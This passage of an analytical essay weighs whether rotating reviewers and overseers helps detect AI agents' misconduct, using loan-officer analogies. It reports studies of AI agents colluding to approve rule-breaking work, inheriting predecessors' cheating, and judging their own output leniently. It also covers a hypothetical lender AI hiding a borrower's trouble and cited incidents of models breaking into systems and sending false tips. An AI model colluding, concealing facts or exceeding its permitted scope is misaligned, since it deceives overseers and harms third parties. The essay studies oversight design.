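The paper does not test its proposal, and Idowu and colleagues call their analysis primarily conceptual. They also raise a problem that banks do not have. A developer can copy, modify or restart an agent very easily, so it is unclear when a changed agent counts as a new one. An operator who installs a new model but keeps the old memory may have changed very little.

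### Replacing one of two colluding agents

Cahyono (October 2026) tested part of the idea in *Sticky Collusion*. Agents worked in pairs, each checking some code and then judging the other's work. A rule let an agent approve its partner's work only on the basis of a complete record, but the setup made it impossible to send one, and a reward usually favored approval. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents approved anyway.

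Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted it from that point under different conditions, so each comparison began with the same history. The experiment used three models, with 15 saved histories for each, and 1,325 runs in all. The table shows the share of the next five episodes that were collusive. A "new" agent is a copy of the same model with its memory erased.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
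|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues, same agents | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward ends and agents are told, same agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward ends, one new agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, two new agents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one new agent | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, two new agents | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. The agents' memory then kept it going after the reward ended.

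With the reward gone and one agent replaced, the two agents never jointly approved work against the rule, because the new agent never did so. The agent that stayed still did so in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its judgments, so an operator who counted only joint approvals would have thought the problem was solved when it wasn't.

Collusion usually came back while the reward continued. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one new agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs with one new agent and 4 of 15 with two. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run, whether one or both agents were new. Bringing in a different developer's model did not prevent collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

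In the same-model swaps, though, no pair colluded in the first episode, because the newcomer always refused at first. That early refusal may be the most useful result of the swap for an overseer, much as a loan officer's successor has the most reason to report problems soon after she arrives. The refusal is a crude signal, however, because new agents refused both sound and faulty work when the full record was missing.

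Other remedies had mixed results. A penalty with an audit message naming the violation cut collusion to 19% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. Removing the cause by letting agents send complete records worked much better. Agents with a history of collusion then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

Cahyono reports some further results as exploratory. They come from GPT-6-Luna alone, often from only five or ten histories:

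- Telling the remaining agent that it had a new partner made no difference. It still approved 73% of the work against the rule.
- When an auditor asked agents with a history of collusion whether the complete record had arrived, none of their 60 answers falsely claimed that it had, although a truthful answer cost the partner points. In the same episodes they approved 50 of 60 pieces of work.
- On database searches instead of code, telling the agents that the reward had ended nearly stopped the collusion, which fell to 1 of 25 episodes.

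The second result suggests that a direct question may sometimes reveal a breach without rotation. The third is a reason not to generalize from one kind of task.

The experiment tested whether a swap breaks up a harmful relationship. It did not test whether a newcomer uncovers old problems, because the newcomer could not see what had happened before and had nobody to report it to. It also did not test the threat of exposure that made Argentine loan officers more candid, because an AI agent has no career to protect and Cahyono did not warn any agent that a successor would review its work.

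### What the new model inherits

A new loan officer takes over the previous officer's files, as does an AI model that replaces another in the middle of a task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests such handovers between models. The second model receives the messages and files of a weaker model that has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. To pass, the second model must check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

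Leading models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many cases the new model identified the cheating as wrong but left it in place. This could still help an overseer who wanted to hear about the problem. In a small follow-up, showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed had mixed effects.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in simulated stock trading. Models that kept to their assigned goal when working alone often drifted from it when starting from a weaker agent's history. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift.

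An AI successor can receive its predecessor's whole transcript, so a swap loses less knowledge than a human rotation, but the transcript may also pass on the misconduct. Deleting only part of the memory does not reliably stop this. When Cahyono removed the messages, the private notes or the stated reasons for each judgment, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Erasing the whole memory stopped the collusion, but it also left the successor unable to compare the present with the past. An operator would do better to store the transcript where the working agents cannot alter it and give it to a separate reviewer as evidence.

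### Do different models make different mistakes?

A reviewer that has never worked with an agent may still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections. In the collection covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

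In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Keeping only the best model from each developer did not help.

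Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as AI panels. The estimate probably overstates the independence of human panels, because it draws human answers at random for each item and so cannot capture the training and outlook that colleagues such as bank examiners share.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Each model made only about 30 errors in 400 items, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of its margin of error is 0.42.

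An operator can use the correlation to estimate the gain from replacing one of these reviewers with another. If two reviewers are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the second will be wrong in a fraction p + r(1 − p) of the cases the first got wrong. With p at 0.08 and r at 0.56, that fraction is about 60%, so the replacement would correct about 40% of its predecessor's mistakes. An independent reviewer of the same skill would correct 92%.

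A weaker reviewer can be more useful for this purpose. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller models. These were wrong on 34% of the items, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. A similar calculation suggests that one of these smaller models would correct about 55% of a leading model's mistakes. It would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct judgments, so someone would have to determine which objections were sound.

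Voting is a poor way to choose among AI models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so somebody who looked up the law could have picked out the correct answer on most of the questions the vote got wrong.

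### Reviewers that favor familiar work

Models also tend to judge their own output generously. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, and the effect ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions. Better answers cannot explain the effect, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, so an operator cannot remove it by hiding the names.

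*Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images to test whether models miss their own errors, which is a separate issue from whether they favor their own style. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjustment for how lenient each was in general. This is a good reason not to let a model review its own work, at least without new evidence.

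Switching to another model from the same developer may help only partly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of older, freely downloadable models, none of which judged its own answers. Each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the others. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

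*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues, however, found that Llama had a small preference for its own family. Kim and colleagues also point to a cause other than favoritism, which is that a judge will mark another model's wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

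### Choosing a reviewer that differs

The developer's name is a weak guide to whether two models are independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure differences between models more directly. They used a compression program to estimate how many patterns two models' writing had in common, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. After correction for chance, the score for shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

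Using a different model for the reviewer helps with some kinds of error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer using a different model from the writer's found 58% of factual errors, while a reviewer using the same model found 48%. For consistency errors, the figures were 53% and 37%. On code, the different model found slightly more errors (40% against 37%), but more of its objections were wrong and its overall score was lower.

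The same model can also be a useful reviewer if it has new evidence to examine. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the gains from same-model checking partly to a narrower task and partly to evidence that the model didn't consult on its first attempt. Suppose an agent reports that it has paid a supplier. A different model that reads only the report may find it plausible, while the original model could discover that no money had left the account if it were told to check the bank's own records.

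## Rotating human reviewers who all read the same AI-produced records

Imagine a lender with 4,000 small business borrowers. AI agents interview applicants, make most of the decisions, collect payments and write all the records, including loan files, minutes of credit meetings and monthly summaries. A human head of oversight approves the larger loans and can overrule any decision. The lender replaces her every three years, hoping her successor will find whatever she missed or kept quiet about.

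One borrower, a trucking company, owes $2 million. Last spring it lost the customer that provided half its revenue. The AI learned this in a call with the owner, but in the file it wrote only that the company was diversifying its customers. It also began lending the company enough extra each year to cover the interest. The omission might be deliberate or just a bad summary. Either way, the next overseer will see a growing company that has never missed a payment.

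### Five overseers and one file

Suppose each overseer has a 30% chance of discovering a problem like this one. If five overseers investigate independently, the chance that at least one discovers it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That figure is roughly right if each overseer visits the trucking company and talks to its customers herself, but not if all five depend on the same file. If the AI leaves a sign of the trouble in only 30% of such files, and any careful reader would notice it, the first overseer finds those cases and her four successors find no others, so the chance stays at 30%.

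Most files probably fall in between. If a file contains a sign of the trouble with probability s, and each reader of such a file notices it with probability r, then at least one of n readers finds the trouble with probability s × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). One reader has a 30% chance in every row of the table, but adding readers helps much more in some rows than in others.

| Why one overseer finds 30% of problems | Five overseers | Any number of overseers |
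|---|---|---|
| Each gathers her own evidence | 83% | approaches 100% |
| 60% of files contain a sign, and a reader notices it half the time | 58% | approaches 60% |
| 30% of files contain a sign, and every reader notices it | 30% | 30% |

Rotation can compensate for inattentive readers but not for evidence missing from the records. The lender could not tell from one overseer's results which row applied to it. Having a second person reread the same files would help a little. If she found many problems the overseer had missed, careless reading would be part of the trouble. If she found none, the files might be sound or might all lack the same facts, and the lender would need evidence from elsewhere to find out which.

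Rotation is also slow. With three-year terms, the fifth overseer arrives at the start of the 13th year, so even the 83% would come too late for most loans.

Human organizations have the same difficulty. Successive managers of Daiwa's New York branch, for example, read statements that one trader had forged. But at an ordinary lender, several people write about the same borrower. A loan officer's file may describe the trucking company as healthy while a colleague's email mentions the lost customer, and the contradiction can reveal the problem. At the AI-run lender, the minutes may agree with the file simply because the same system wrote both, so an overseer can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

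### Who would fear a successor?

In Argentina, the prospect of exposure seems to have done more to surface problems than the incoming officer's reading of the file. Hertzberg and colleagues found that the ratings outgoing and incoming officers gave around a scheduled move predicted default equally well. By then the outgoing officers had become candid. Without that pressure to be candid, rotation at the AI-run lender would lose much of what made it useful at the bank.

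The AI that wrote the misleading file has no career for a successor to damage. Operators can punish an AI agent in other ways, such as restricting what it may do, but Idowu and colleagues point out that threats of future punishment lose credibility when someone can easily reset or copy the agent. A developer might instead penalize the AI during training whenever a later review exposes something it left out. But the penalty would apply only to omissions that reviewers found, so if they all relied on the AI's own files, training could favor the omissions that were hardest to notice.

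The human overseer of an AI-run lender has a career to protect, but she may have no private information to hide. The Argentine loan officers were in regular personal contact with their borrowers and knew things that were not in the bank's records. The overseer mostly knows what the AI has written, and she cannot hide news she has never heard, such as a lost customer. She may also feel less responsible for the loan. At the Argentine bank, candor declined and recovered more among officers who had made more loans, which fits the idea that people hide bad news about their own decisions. An overseer who only approved the AI's recommendation might therefore report bad news more readily, which would leave less concealment for rotation to undo.

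According to Bhowal and colleagues, hard information lets rotation discipline people, and the AI-run lender would have plenty of it. But if the AI entered all the figures, management would learn little about the borrower by checking them against one another.

Suppose the incumbent does know about the trouble. If she noticed the growing loan balance and ignored it, her successor can find the same entries, and the threat of exposure may work much as it did in Argentina. If the trucking company's owner told her in a private phone call that nobody recorded, the threat is weaker because she knows her successor is unlikely to find out.

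### How likely must exposure be?

The Argentine model can be extended to show how the incumbent's choice depends on her successor's chance of finding the trouble. The calculation is new, not taken from Hertzberg and colleagues. It describes a human incumbent, not an AI, and assumes that her employer judges her partly by the loans she approved.

With the earlier numbers for the Argentine model, the borrower is in trouble with probability 0.32 if the incumbent is skilled and 0.68 if she is not. If she reports the trouble, her reputation becomes 0.466 (rounded to 0.47 in the earlier table).

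The original model gives the successor an even chance of detecting the trouble. Call that chance d instead. If the incumbent stays silent and the successor reports the trouble, her reputation falls to 0.32. If the successor finds nothing, it becomes (1 − 0.32d)/(2 − d). On average, hiding the trouble leaves her with

0.32d + (1 − d)(1 − 0.32d)/(2 − d).

At d = 0.5 this is 0.44, so she does better to report. Hiding is better again once d falls below about 0.31.

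That threshold assumes the lender already expects overseers to hide bad news. If the lender expects them to be candid, an overseer who is caught loses more, and the threshold is about 0.20. The table compares the two cases. Reporting leaves her with 0.466 in both.

| Successor's chance of finding the trouble | Reputation from hiding, if the lender expects concealment | Reputation from hiding, if the lender expects candor |
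|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.440 | 0.389 |
| 40% | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| 30% | 0.468 | 0.443 |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 10% | 0.491 | 0.489 |

Between about 20% and 31%, either habit can persist. Where people at a lender normally speak up, they might keep doing so even with fairly weak checks, while people at another lender with the same checks might stay silent.

If the AI's records contain a sign of the trouble only 30% of the time, a successor who depends on them cannot find it more often than that, however well she reads them. If she also overlooks half the signs, her chance is 15%, and the incumbent does better to hide the trouble whatever the lender expects. The thresholds of 0.31 and 0.20 are not targets for a real organization, because the differences in reputation near them are tiny and other values of p and q would move them. The more dependable result is that poorer evidence for the successor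 weakens the incumbent's reason to be honest.

### An overseer leaves and the AI stays

Rotation can still end a relationship that has made an overseer lenient. An overseer who has seen three years of sensible recommendations from an AI may approve its proposals with little more than a glance. Even without new evidence, her successor may well ask why the trucking company needs another increase.

Rotation helps less if the AI briefs each new reviewer. It can tell all of them that the trucking company is a long-standing customer in the middle of a planned expansion, so they start with the same view of the borrower. The AI may also have records of which explanations satisfied earlier reviewers and which files they opened. A newcomer who knows almost nothing about the AI would then be overseeing a system with years of information about people in her job.

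An AI could drift this way without planning to manipulate anyone, simply by learning to write briefings that people approve of. But deliberate steering has also been reported. In a set of case studies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes AI agents altering records, mislabeling a transcript and steering a human coworker. The case studies show that such behavior is possible but don't measure how often it would happen at a lender.

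A new reviewer could protect herself by choosing some loans, reading the original documents and writing down her own opinion before any briefing. Her predecessor could then brief her in person. That would preserve some of the predecessor's knowledge, but most of that knowledge came from the AI's files, and the predecessor may have reasons to describe the loans favorably.

### Who noticed when AI systems misbehaved

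Recent incidents give some idea of where the evidence comes from when an AI does something its overseers did not want, though none involved rotation or an AI-run lender.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions on real websites, including the submission of a sensitive form. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) reported that the police had a copy from the start, but it went to a spam folder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither side knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic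 AI* reports that the police learned of it when the company notified them on October 7.

The developer's logs were also the source in four cases where Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff discovered that the search had missed a group of relevant transcripts. They found the fourth case, dating from January, in that group. METR's involvement thus helped uncover a problem before its investigators reported anything.

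An outsider noticed the behavior in a separate case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed a Claude model going beyond the intended scope of its tests in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had run the tests itself, so it did not have to rely on the developer to learn what had happened.

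These cases support keeping good logs and letting outsiders run their own tests. They are less informative about concealment, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence in the four break-ins. They also include only incidents that somebody noticed, so they would not include a case where an AI omitted something from the logs and no outsider saw it.

The Philadelphia tip also shows that an outsider can have independent evidence without recognizing it. The trucking company's former customer knows it has stopped placing orders, but it has no reason to tell the lender and may not know the lender exists.

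### What the shared-records argument leaves out

A new overseer can notice something in an old file that earlier ones missed. For example, one who used to manage a trucking business might ask why the company is buying 40% less fuel while its loan grows. The fuel figures may have been in the file for years without anyone thinking to look at them. In the earlier formula, she raises r, the chance that a reader notices a sign already in the file. This is a good reason to choose successors with different backgrounds, especially if the AI keeps far more original material than a loan officer would.

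She could also question an AI, though how she does so may matter. In its study of the break-ins, Anthropic examined a model that had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. An overseer could likewise give a fresh copy of the lender's AI the trucking company's bank entries without the file's account of an expansion.

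Asking the original model to explain itself worked less well. Its answers were inconsistent, and were more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see them. This evidence comes from one model in one incident, but it is a reason not to treat an AI's explanation of its own file as a separate check.

Bad loans are eventually discovered because the AI cannot write a payment into the lender's bank account, but the AI can delay the discovery. If the trucking company pays 7.5% interest and borrows the money each year to pay it, it appears to be up to date while its debt grows from $2 million to about $2.48 million in three years. By then the overseer who approved the first increase has left. A default would reveal the loss, but not whether the AI had known about the danger or had simply been wrong.

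Defaults are more useful when counted across many loans. If the AI gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 20 should default. If 45 do, and there has been no recession or similar shock, its ratings are probably too favorable. An overseer can make this comparison without trusting any individual file, if she counts defaults from the payments the bank received and treats as suspect any loan that was increased to cover its own interest. The comparison would not detect a single misleading file, but it could reveal ratings that are too favorable across many loans.

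The strongest argument for the AI-run lender is that its records could be better than a human organization's. A loan officer leaves no transcript of a conversation over lunch, but the AI's calls, messages and decisions could all leave traces, and the lender could store them where the AI could not change or delete them. A successor might then reconstruct events from ten years earlier in more detail than any Argentine officer could have.

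That argument depends on distinguishing what the AI did from how it explained its actions. A payment system entry showing that the AI increased the loan on May 3 is good evidence, while a note calling the increase part of an expansion plan is only the AI's account. Anthropic's first report on the break-ins relied on the models' own reasoning and concluded that they had believed they were attacking simulated targets. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning would have missed one of the break-ins, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A successor who reads more of an AI's explanations could therefore learn its account in more detail without learning anything more about the borrower.

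### Asking customers and counterparties

The most direct remedy is to ask someone who does not depend on the AI for the answer. An overseer could contact the trucking company, its bank and its main customers, though one call to the former customer might be enough. Daiwa's managers could similarly have asked the custodian for the branch's true balance. The overseer should find telephone numbers in a company register instead of the loan file, and receive replies through a channel that the AI can neither read nor alter.

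Most of the cost is staff time. If the lender checked 200 of its 4,000 borrowers each year and spent three hours on each, it would need 600 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. Borrowers would have to agree to such inquiries in their loan contracts. Some would reasonably object, because a customer who hears from a company's lender may assume the company is in trouble and buy elsewhere.

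The people she asks may have motives of their own. The trucking company's owner benefits from the extra credit and may repeat the story about expansion. A customer might refuse to discuss a supplier, or not reply at all. If the customer's AI answers, it may pass on information that the lender's AI supplied earlier. The overseer should therefore ask for evidence that originated outside the lender, such as a cancelled contract or a bank's record of incoming payments.

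She would also need to choose some of the borrowers herself, because an AI that controlled the list could send her to 200 healthy companies without falsifying any replies.

### Keeping the log in another system

A separate system could record the AI's actions as they happen. Idowu and colleagues recommend that operators log agents' messages, actions and memory changes by default. They also want different people to operate and monitor the agents, so that a team responsible for performance does not control the thresholds for detecting misconduct.

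At the lender, an outside company could keep copies of every call, payment instruction and version of a loan file. The overseer could then hear the trucking company's owner report the lost customer, even though the AI had left this out of the summary. She could also compare the first version of the file with the final one.

Storing such a log is easier than reading it. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about 153,000 hours, or some 85 working years. The lender would have far fewer records, but it would probably still need an AI to search them, and a similar model might overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the files. Recording every conversation also intrudes on borrowers' privacy.

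An accurate log can prove that the owner told the AI that business was good, but not that this was true. A log also helps only if someone uses it.

### Redoing random cases from scratch

The lender could also draw a few loans at random each year and have people reassess them without the AI's file. The reviewers would start with the borrower's name and the loan amount, obtain the accounts directly, visit the business and record their own rating before comparing it with the AI's. The AI must not be able to predict the draw. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

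This goes further than the American program in which examiners read randomly chosen loan files, and it takes much more staff time. If each reassessment takes 20 hours, 40 of them take 800 hours, almost half of one employee's year. The reviewers must also know how to judge a borrower, and a lender that has left the work to AI for a decade may employ few people who still know how.

A random sample will probably catch a common problem but miss a rare one. If 100 of the 4,000 files are misleading, a sample of 40 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and three yearly samples have about a 95% chance. If only four files are misleading, the chance in any year is about 4%. These figures assume that the reviewers recognize every misleading file they redo. The lender could improve the odds of finding the most expensive problems by making larger loans more likely to be selected.

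Skilled examiners often rate the same bank differently, so a reviewer who rates the trucking company one grade lower than the AI did has not proved that the AI hid anything. Her discovery that half the company's revenue disappeared last spring is much better evidence.

Another copy of the AI could redo the cases cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes. The lender could also rerun the original AI with altered evidence to see whether its decisions change. Anthropic did this with one of the break-ins, restarting the model partway through and making it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model's behavior barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous, which cast doubt on its stated reason for carrying on. The lender could similarly rerun the decision to increase the trucking loan, with the lost customer mentioned in the first line, to learn whether the AI would have made the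 same decision when the bad news was easy to see. Nobody can perform this test on a human loan officer, though the lender would learn nothing more from it about the trucking company itself.

Some of the human reassessments could happen at the handover, when a new overseer has no past approvals to defend. Reassessing ten randomly chosen loans would take her about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Meanwhile, the outgoing overseer or a deputy would have to keep approving loans, and both the outgoing overseer and the AI would have to wait to brief her until she had written down her own ratings.
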